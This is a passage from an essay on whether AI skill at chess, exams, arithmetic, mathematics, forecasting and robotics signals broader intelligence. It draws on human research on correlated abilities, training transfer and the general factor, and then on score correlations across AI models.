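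DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, so the network that mastered Go could not play chess. Only the training procedure was general, and it was later used much more widely than Deep Blue's methods. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, by treating the search as a single-player game. In 2024 AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

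A 2016 prediction that AlphaGo would lead to better mathematics would have come true eight years later, although AlphaGo itself never learned any mathematics. In matrix multiplication and formal proof, as in Go, a program can check with certainty whether an attempt has succeeded.

### Aristo's science exams

School exams seem closer to higher cognition than board games, because they ask about the world in ordinary language. In 2014 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence started Aristo, a program to answer school science questions, as a step towards machines that understand science. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, report that the best system of 2016 scored 59.3 per cent on an eighth-grade science exam, for pupils aged about fourteen. Three years later Aristo scored 91.6 per cent on New York State's Regents exam for the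 same grade. That score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the Regents exam.

Aristo did not rely on shortcuts to reach its score. When Clark and colleagues gave a retrained version only the answer options, without the questions, it scored 38 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Aristo also averaged 93.3 per cent on exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in their dataset.

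Clark and colleagues also gave Aristo five kinds of question that it had not trained on. It handled "not" correctly 94 per cent of the time, and conditions joined by "and" 80 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on how many there were. It did worse at reversing its answer when a comparison was reversed (67 per cent) and at judging whether a reported event had really happened (66.5 per cent). It scored only 6 per cent at counting. A typical counting question says that Daniel picked up a football, dropped it and got the milk, and asks how many objects he is holding. Aristo usually chose "three", so it did much worse than random guessing. A fourteen-year-old who scored 90 per cent in science would not miss such questions. But Clark and colleagues knew from other experiments that Aristo could answer all five kinds almost perfectly if they trained it on them, so it failed because it lacked practice,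 not because its underlying method couldn't learn them.

Clark and colleagues wrote that a machine that had fully understood a textbook should be able to do more than score well on an exam. It should also be able to write its own answers, design an experiment, explain and discuss its reasoning, and learn from an expert who corrects it. They thought these abilities were still largely beyond the technology but might come sooner than expected. By 2023 chatbots could do all of this in some form except learn from an expert's corrections, which they could use within a conversation but not keep afterwards.

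Aristo's score therefore came a few years before much broader abilities, and the way it rose explains why. Aristo combined eight separate solvers, some of which searched a collection of texts for a stated answer or linked facts extracted from text. The two that dominated its final score were adaptations of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Facebook had built for general use. Much of the rise to over 90 per cent therefore came from a technology that was about to improve many other things. Deep Blue's gains came from chess chips and chess knowledge, so they were evidence of little besides better chess. A forecaster in 2019 would have learned more from knowing why Aristo's score had risen than from the score itself.

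### Fluent writing before reliable arithmetic

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could write convincing prose but was unreliable at arithmetic, a combination that would have seemed absurd for most of the history of computing. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues report that people could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. It added two-digit numbers without error, but got 80 per cent of three-digit sums right, about 25 per cent of four-digit sums and 9 per cent of five-digit sums. It multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 29 per cent of the time.

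A language model learns arithmetic from examples in text, although it runs on hardware that multiplies perfectly. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and hardly any of their products appear in print, so a model can't rely on recall. It has to learn the procedure, including how to carry digits, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Writing allows more variation, since many different words can continue a sentence well.

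GPT-3 therefore wrote fluently without being reliable at arithmetic, and nobody could have predicted the quality of its writing from its arithmetic. Developers later closed most of the gap by having models write out intermediate steps or call a calculator.

### From word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems that need a few steps of simple arithmetic. GPT-3 solved about a third of the test problems after training on the rest. It reached 55 per cent when it wrote a hundred solutions to each problem and a second model, trained to recognise correct ones, picked the best. A year later Google researchers got 57 per cent from their model PaLM just by showing it a few examples with the working written out. The same model scored 18 per cent when the examples left out the working.

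In July 2025, four years after GSM8K, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected models to become so good so soon, but the result did not mean that research would follow, because olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was obviously not in clear view. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the obstacles, but added that some of them might soon be overcome.

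AI systems had already begun to make progress on research mathematics. By late May 2025, four mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and selection, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

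AI began solving famous problems soon afterwards. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the change to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In September it solved the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 results at once.

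On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided Claude towards a combination of two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him.

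Expectations had been far too low. In 2024 the survey *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* called it science fiction that machines might prove interesting, deep conjectures by themselves. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters had put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent, according to Understanding AI. The proof came sixteen months after Litt's comment.

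People expected too much to follow when machines mastered chess, and they underestimated what would follow olympiad gold. Olympiad and research problems differ in length and novelty, but both involve proofs that a computer can check. Olympiad mathematics is therefore closer to research mathematics than chess is to everyday planning, even if the step to research felt enormous to mathematicians.

### Which mathematics models do well

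Progress within mathematics has been uneven too. OpenAI's ten solutions of August 2026 included the first construction of a "non-sofic" group, whose existence had been one of the main open questions in group theory. A few days later, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that nearly all the most famous problems that models had solved called for an example or a counterexample. Models could also prove general theorems, but not at the same level.

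Gowers doubts that the logical form of these problems explains the pattern. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Gluskin proved in 1981 that in every dimension n there are two normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) whose distance from each other, on a standard measure, is at least a fixed multiple of n. Written out formally, the two results look much alike:

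- Vinogradov: there is an N such that for every odd n ≥ N there are primes p₁, p₂, p₃ with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n.
- Gluskin: there is a c > 0 such that for every n there are n-dimensional spaces X, Y with d(X, Y) ≥ cn.

Yet mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a theorem and Gluskin's as an example. They classify the two differently because of what they find hard about each, and the logical form of the results doesn't capture this.

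Gowers's own explanation starts from two obvious strengths of language models: they can draw on a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to make many failed attempts. Some ways of finding an example suit them well, such as going through a stock of standard objects, or choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works. Other ways, such as working out what properties the object must have before specifying it, or repeatedly correcting a failed guess, depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose" for progress, and thinks people use it to discard most approaches early.

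An instinct for which steps are promising could matter more than speed. If a proof requires twelve decisions with ten plausible options at each, there are 10^12 paths to try. A mathematician who can reliably narrow each decision to two options has 4,096. A machine that searches all 10^12 paths, working a million times faster than the mathematician, would still finish later.

The evidence for this account is informal. Gowers relies partly on his own conversations with ChatGPT, which kept reducing his question to a supposedly easier one without getting closer to an answer. He also cites experts who were amazed by a solution until they saw that its approach was not very new. He admits that a model's seemingly deep idea may come from a paper in its training data, and suggests that a cleaner experiment would use weaker models shielded from parts of the literature. He did say in advance that proofs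 by new and surprising methods that come to seem natural with hindsight would convince him that models had reached human level much more broadly. His example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about avoiding certain patterns in large sets.

The Riemann proof came three months later, and it is a theorem rather than a counterexample. It is still unclear whether it also meets Gowers's standard. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance "completely different ingredients" in the November proof. Claude's explanation in ordinary language runs to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge has not released it, so mathematicians know that the proof is correct but not yet how much of it is new theory.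 This matters for other abilities because deciding which ideas deserve more work is part of judgement in any field, while broad reading and fast search help most where failed attempts take few resources and are easy to recognise.

Litt described a different kind of unevenness in January 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Models were better than him at proving inequalities and seemed useful in optimisation, where they can explore a problem by writing code. In algebraic geometry and number theory, they mostly looked for a close match in the literature and added a step or two. He suspected that developers had more training data for the stronger areas, but warned against reading much into the pattern because only three or four models could do serious mathematics. Individual mathematicians also have odd strengths, and people as a group look well-rounded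 partly because there are so many of them.

People's abilities are also uneven, but more predictably so. Vatter, a mathematics professor, writes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that students who can handle advanced material rarely get the basics wrong, whereas models often do.

Litt's list of weak areas was soon out of date, since the Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory. He had also told Epoch AI that the main obstacle to high-quality research, as in any other job, was that models could not carry out tasks that take a person six months. He said he would not be surprised to see good mathematics once they could manage software projects of that length. But the mathematics came while the evaluator METR was still measuring public models' software tasks in hours. His more recent doubts concern the parts of mathematics that nobody can check with Lean. In *Daniel Litt* (September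 2026), Li and Litt described models as still weak at intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

### Forecasting and robots

Two abilities outside mathematics improved over the same period. One is forecasting, which means giving probabilities for events such as a company filing for a stock-market listing by a certain date. It calls for weighing incomplete evidence about people and institutions, and no proof can settle the answer beforehand. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, on 96 questions in the second quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus, and on 99 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each comparison:

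| Period | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the leading side gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability the other side did.

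The summer result is best read as a tie between teams. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The questions also change each season, so part of any change in the results is luck. But in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found that the best systems were probably level with superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding forecasting records.

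Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, doubted in 2025 that language models were suited to forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), he writes that their solutions to open mathematical problems have removed that doubt. He is inferring wider ability from a narrow skill, but his explanation of why bots forecast well does not depend on that inference. He still considers their judgement generally worse than people's, and thinks they make up for it with research. A bot can do a week of his work in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, forecasting, like chess, needs less judgement than people had thought.

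Tournament forecasting also has some of the features of a narrow skill. Each question has a precise wording, a deadline and eventually a correct answer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how companies use this to improve their bots. They give a bot only the information available before some past event, see how well it forecasts, change its instructions and run it again. A tournament doesn't test whether the bot would have noticed which questions were worth asking.

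Robot control is the other case, and a more surprising one, given Moravec's observation that movement is hard for machines. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that people soon used to paint pictures and slice cucumbers with robot arms. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, it briefly led a robotics benchmark ahead of specialised models, although it paused for seconds at a time between movements. But its strengths were familiar ones. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise handling. It would not have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

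In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. With partial credit it scored 71.0, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which was about two months older. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total.

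The models also had help from a separate controller that kept the robot balanced, and each model had five practice runs at every task. Similarly, in Anthropic's own robot tests, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly and did much better when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. The 61 successes are therefore good evidence that a language model can plan a robot's actions, but much weaker evidence that it can control hands as well as a one-year-old can.

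### What the timing can and cannot show

Between mid-2025 and late 2026, models went from olympiad puzzles to the Riemann hypothesis, bots caught up with professional forecasters, and a chatbot's successor learned to steer a simulated humanoid. A common cause could explain why these advances came together, so their timing doesn't show that mathematics drove the other two. Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement in forecasting to the same thing that drives AI elsewhere, a handful of companies spending huge sums on larger language models. Forecasting bots run on those models, and so did the humanoid.

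Progress in each field also had its own causes. Some forecasting companies combine models from several firms and buy data that the models' developers lack. In a physical test described by Laurente-Ticong, new control software raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten, with no change to the model. Even when two skills are both checkable, a model can be better at one than the other, depending on what its developer concentrated on. Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

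The timing fits less well in detail. Between July 2024 and July 2025, AI systems went from solving four olympiad problems to solving five, and the newer systems worked in ordinary language rather than Lean. During most of that year, the professionals' lead over the bots in forecasting grew from 11 points to 20. That may be noise or the effect of harder questions, but it is not what one would expect if each gain in mathematics quickly produced a gain in forecasting. The two series look parallel mainly because both ended much higher than they began.

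The choice of comparisons also matters. Forecasting and robotics come up in this discussion because they improved, but some other abilities did not. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was a thing of the past. He is summarizing his own and other users' impressions, not reporting a measurement. Still, working out what someone wants is a higher capability on almost any definition, and it seems to have got worse in a model that improved on nearly every benchmark.

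Commentators disagreed about what would follow the Riemann proof. Understanding AI suggested that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields, so that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky's prediction doesn't depend on skill in number theory transferring to other fields. Like the verifiability argument, it assumes only that developers will apply the same training wherever they can build a reliable test, as DeepMind did after Go.

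## Evidence from people: correlated abilities and the limits of training

People who are good at hard mathematics are usually good at other things too, so most people would assume that someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis was broadly intelligent. Schools and employers make the same inference from exams and arithmetic, and many people make it from chess. The inference is often sound for people, although practising the skill seems to do little for their other abilities.

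### How closely people's abilities go together

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was among the first to measure the connection between abilities. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he ranked the pupils of a boys' school by their exams in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusting the ranks for age. The four rankings correlated with one another at 0.71 on average, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. He also tested how finely the boys could tell musical pitches apart. Among those who took music lessons, the school subjects correlated at 0.57 with pitch discrimination and at 0.55 with a ranking of musical talent.

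Random errors in a test lower its correlation with everything else, so Spearman divided the observed correlation of 0.56 by the square root of the product of the two sets' internal correlations. These were 0.40 for the musical measures and 0.71 for the school subjects, which gave 0.56/√(0.40 × 0.71), or about 1.04. A second method gave 0.96. He averaged the two results and concluded that what the school subjects had in common was identical to what the musical measures had in common. That conclusion was too strong for a sample of 22 boys, especially as a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

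The basic pattern has held up much better than his conclusion. Scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively, a pattern researchers call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between varied mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single dimension, the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. The two figures are consistent, because if k tests all correlate with one another at r, the dimension that captures the most variance accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of it. For ten tests that correlate at 0.47, this is 52 per cent.

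Correlations of this size make one test a useful but unreliable guide to another. Suppose arithmetic and reasoning scores correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve. People at the 84th percentile in arithmetic will have an average reasoning score at the 69th percentile, but about 28 per cent of them will be below average at reasoning.

Arithmetic is clearly a strong single indicator of the general factor, though it may not be the best. Ilić and Gignac cite a 2015 analysis in which Gignac found that mathematics and arithmetic tests were the strongest indicators in three large test batteries. In the same year, Gignac and Weiss found that Arithmetic had the highest loading, or correlation with the general factor, of any subtest in the WAIS-IV, a widely used intelligence test for adults. However, many other researchers have found that reasoning about unfamiliar problems is a better indicator.

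People's arithmetic scores correlate with their scores on other cognitive tests partly because many other tasks need the same abilities. In the WAIS-IV Arithmetic subtest, people listen to word problems and solve them in their heads within a time limit. They have to understand the question, choose the right operation and remember one result while working out the next.

Chess skill is a weaker indicator of cognitive ability. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies of 1,779 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. Cognitive ability therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in chess skill (0.24 squared). The correlation was similar for reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. It was higher for tests with numerical content (0.35) than for verbal tests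 (0.19), and lowest for visual and spatial tests (0.13).

The correlation with full-scale IQ was only 0.10, not statistically distinguishable from zero. But this figure came from six results, including a correlation of −0.51 among elite young players. Without that group, the correlation was again 0.24.

Chess skill also correlated less strongly with reasoning among stronger and older players. The correlation was 0.32 for players without an official ranking and 0.14 for ranked players, and it was 0.32 for young players and 0.11 for adults. Experienced players may rely more on knowledge of chess and less on general reasoning. The evidence for this is limited, because all the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not, and because researchers mostly measured unranked players' skill with a chess test instead of a rating. Ranked players also varied less in skill, which lowers the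 correlation. The standard correction for this raises 0.14 only to about 0.19, so the narrower range of skill probably does not explain the whole gap.

Whether someone plays chess is a better indicator of their cognitive ability than how well they play. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests, so the average player does better than about 69 per cent of non-players. Chess may improve cognitive ability, or people with higher ability may be more likely to take it up.

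### Calculating prodigies

Some people with extraordinary arithmetic skill have had no comparable ability in anything else. Jedediah Buxton, an eighteenth-century English farm labourer, could multiply enormous numbers in his head but barely write his name. When his hosts in London took him to see the actor David Garrick in *Richard III*, he is said to have spent the performance counting the words Garrick spoke.

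Zacharias Dase, born in 1824, multiplied two eight-digit numbers in 54 seconds and calculated π to 200 decimal places. Yet a mathematician reportedly tried for six weeks to teach him the elements of mathematics and failed. Other gifted calculators, including Carl Friedrich Gauss and John von Neumann, were among the greatest mathematicians of their time.

These cases are rare, so they are compatible with a strong correlation in the population. They also show that arithmetic skill is likely to be a poor guide to other abilities when someone acquires it in an unusual way. Most people learn arithmetic at school along with everything else, so their skill reflects how well they learn in general. Dase and Buxton combined an unusual memory for numbers with an immense amount of practice, so their skill gave less reason to expect other abilities from them.

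### What practice in one skill does for others

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) directly tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s until they were much faster. They were tested on marking other kinds of words before and after the practice. In another experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved less on other shapes than on similar rectangles, and some did not improve on the test areas at all.

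Their explanation was that practice helps with a second task only where the two tasks share identical elements. For example, someone who learns that they tend to guess too low can correct for it with triangles as well as rectangles. They also noted that their evidence didn't rule out that practice might make people faster at learning a second task even if it didn't make them better at it. The suggested test of Toner's guess about AI would check for this effect by counting how many examples a mathematically trained model needs in a new field.

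Later researchers ran many trials of activities that seem to exercise the mind in general. Sala and Gobet combined results from trials in which children received chess lessons, music lessons or exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The trials compared these children's later schoolwork and cognitive test scores with those of a control group. Children in passive control groups carried on as usual, while those in active control groups took up a different new activity. Only a comparison with an active group can separate the effect of chess lessons, for example, from the effects of novelty, attention and the expectation of improvement.

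| Training | All trials | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported | 0.10 (one trial) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The figures are differences in standard deviations. An effect of 0.25 would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, while 0.03 would move the child only to the 51st. Working-memory exercises did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even against active control groups, but the benefit was limited to similar tasks.

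Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reached the same conclusion from a larger body of evidence. Their 332 samples had nearly 22,000 participants and also covered video games and adults of all ages. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12, but it fell to 0.00 when they counted only trials with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Only three chess samples had active control groups, so the evidence that chess lessons have no wider benefit is weaker than the evidence about working memory training.

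These conclusions are disputed. Au and colleagues found that the type of control group made no meaningful difference, but Gobet and Sala object that they counted some trials more than once and mixed near and far transfer. *Near and far transfer* argues that Sala and Gobet excluded near-transfer results from only some comparisons in their data on music, and its reanalysis of those data found a significant benefit. In a 2026 trial with older adults, *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, people who practised controlling their attention and switching between tasks became better than an active control group at remembering to do things later, such as running an errand. This gain is useful, but remembering an intention while doing something else is fairly close to what they had practised.

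Some researchers have defended far transfer by pointing out that the people who improve most on the trained task also improve most on other tests. Gobet and Sala explain why this is weak evidence. A child who sleeps badly before the first testing session will score low on every test that day, and all the scores will recover at the second session whether or not the training did anything. Correlated gains can therefore come from a shared cause other than the training, and only a control group can show whether the training caused them.

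A skill can be a good sign of ability even if practising it does not raise that ability. Suppose a chess score is the sum of general ability and the effect of coaching, and the two are uncorrelated. If every child has had the same amount of coaching, ranking the children by score also ranks them by ability. If the effect of coaching varies as much between children as ability does, the correlation between score and ability falls from 1 to 0.71. If the standard deviation of the coaching effect is three times that of ability, the correlation falls to 0.32.

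Suppose a school gives all its pupils another year of chess lessons, which raises everyone's chess score by the same amount but leaves their general ability unchanged. The ranking stays the same, so chess scores indicate pupils' relative ability as well as before, but a head teacher who took the higher scores for greater intelligence would be wrong. A correlation between people therefore does not show what a gain over time predicts, because that depends on what caused the gain. When a child's arithmetic improves between the ages of seven and ten, by contrast, reasoning and vocabulary usually improve too, since growing up and going to school affect all three.

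Most of the training in these studies was also fairly short, so they provide good evidence about the effects of a course of chess lessons but cannot show how ten years of mathematics affects thinking.

### Why the abilities correlate

Psychologists disagree about what produces the general factor, and the answer affects whether we should expect one in machines. Spearman proposed a common cause, which he called mental energy. Modern candidates include the brain's processing speed and working memory capacity. If one of these limits performance on every task, a person who scores well on one test will probably score well on others. A machine would show the same pattern only if its abilities also shared a limit.

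Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed that test scores can correlate without a single common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes and that each test draws on some of them. If a vocabulary test and a reasoning test each use a random half of 100 equally important processes, they will share about 25. The correlation is the number they share divided by the number each uses, which is 25/50, or 0.5. This is close to the correlation between real tests, although no single process in Thomson's model affects every test.

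van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), list the standard objections to this account. Some very narrow tests are strong indicators of the general factor, although they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although they seem to have a lot in common. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the loss of widely shared processes should weaken many.

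Their own explanation is that abilities help one another to grow. They compare the mind to a lake in which clean water, plants and fish all benefit one another. A lake that is healthy in one respect will tend to be healthy in others, but no hidden "lake quality" makes it so. In the same way, a better memory helps a child to learn strategies for solving problems, and better strategies help the child to use memory efficiently. The model describes the growth of each ability xᵢ as

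dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all other abilities j.

Here aᵢ is the rate of growth, Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If there are only two abilities, K₁ and K₂ vary equally and independently from child to child, and each ability helps the other with strength M, then solving the two equations gives a correlation of 2M/(1 + M²) between the adult abilities. When M is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, so fairly weak help is enough to produce a correlation like those between real tests.

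The failure of short training to spread to other abilities is weak evidence against the idea that abilities strengthen one another. In this model, their final levels depend only on their limits and on the strength of these effects. If a course of exercises raises x₁ without changing its limit, K₁, the model implies that x₁ will fall back to its earlier level and any resulting gains in other abilities will fade too.

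If abilities start out independent and become connected as they grow, the general factor should get stronger during childhood. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), Gignac tested this in about 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. He found only a weak increase up to about age ten, and much or all of it seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. He did not consider the result decisive.

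A common cause, shared processes and mutual help can all produce the same correlations, so the general factor cannot show which of them is responsible. The difference matters for a machine. If Thomson's account is right, good arithmetic is a reason to expect wider ability only if the machine also uses its arithmetic processes for other things. A language model may well do so, while the multiplying circuit in a calculator has no other use. If the account of van der Maas and colleagues is right, the inference depends on whether learning arithmetic made it easier for the system to learn anything else.

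### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members of both groups who have the same ability can expect the same score. Psychologists check this before they compare, for instance, people who took a test in different languages. In the simplest version, they write

score = τ + λ × ability + error,

where τ is the starting level and λ is how much the score rises with ability. For a fair comparison, both numbers must be the same in the two groups. If children who have just moved to England take an arithmetic test made up of English word problems, they will score lower than equally numerate classmates, because τ is lower for them. A teacher who ignored this would underestimate their arithmetic.

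A difference in λ is more serious, because the score may then stop being informative. Suppose ability in the equation means reasoning. Among people, a higher arithmetic score suggests better reasoning, so λ is well above zero. Nearly all pocket calculators would get full marks on the same test, and their scores would be the same whatever else they could do, so for them λ is zero and the test doesn't measure reasoning.

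The same can happen with a memory test. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and those who can repeat more tend to do somewhat better at other tasks. A program a few lines long can repeat a million. It would score as a genius by human norms, although it only stores the digits and prints them. For language models, Ilić and Gignac suggest that context window size could serve as a rough measure of short-term memory. But a developer can enlarge the window for its own sake, and we cannot assume that the model will then reason better, although we would expect better reasoning from a person with that good a memory.

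AI models also show a general factor, but similar correlations don't establish that the tests measure the same thing in models as in people. Krakauer points out that models are not a random sample from a population, whereas participants in a psychological study ideally are. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text, and aim for high scores on known benchmarks.

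Spearman faced a version of one of these problems. In a group of village children, he found a correlation of −0.25 between sensory discrimination and rated intelligence. When he corrected for measurement error and removed the influence of age, it became +0.41. He put little trust in either number, but concluded that an irrelevant factor can reverse a result. A model's release date could distort correlations in the same way as a child's age, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

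After IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that it would probably do badly at reasoning, because its engineers had built it for the quiz. As Ilić and Gignac describe it, he offered to have experts on human intelligence devise a unique set of IQ tests for computers. At the first level of the challenge, programmers could add data and algorithms after seeing what the tests required. At the second, the machine would have to rely on the data and algorithms it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence.

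Detterman's second level would prevent programmers from preparing a machine for the particular test, which is how Watson won. It would not establish measurement invariance, because the experts would still choose their questions based on what has worked with people. To find out whether the tests indicate wider ability in machines, researchers would have to give the tests to many machines and see whether those that score higher are also better at planning, judgement and learning from experience.

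## Correlations between scores across AI models

Researchers can study AI models much as Spearman studied schoolboys, by comparing their scores on different tests. Developers have released thousands of models, and testers have run many of them on the same benchmarks. Models that are good at arithmetic are usually good at other things too. Scores tend to correlate more strongly across models than across people, but researchers disagree about why.

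### How a table of scores yields a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance between models. If all its weights are positive and it captures far more variance than any other component, researchers usually call it a general factor.

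If four benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first principal component would explain about 25 per cent of the variance in their scores. If they correlate at 0.90 on average, the formula used above for human tests gives (1 + 3 × 0.90)/4, or about 92 per cent, and one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the table. If they correlate at 0.43 on average, the formula gives about 57 per cent. The formula is exact only when all the correlations are equal. When they differ, the first component explains at least this much of the variance, and often more.

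With few models, a large first component can also arise by chance. To check for this, Krakauer shuffled each column 10,000 times, which made a model's scores on different benchmarks unrelated. With 22 models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores exceeded 45 per cent in one shuffle out of twenty. With seven models, it exceeded 64 per cent just as often.

Factor analysis, a related method, models only the variance that benchmarks share. It can divide that variance among several factors. Researchers have to decide how many factors to keep and whether to let them correlate, so two teams can report different numbers of factors from similar data.

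### One factor or several

Burnell led one of the first of these studies three years before his work on the ten faculties. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of a text). The reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51, so they had a good deal in common.

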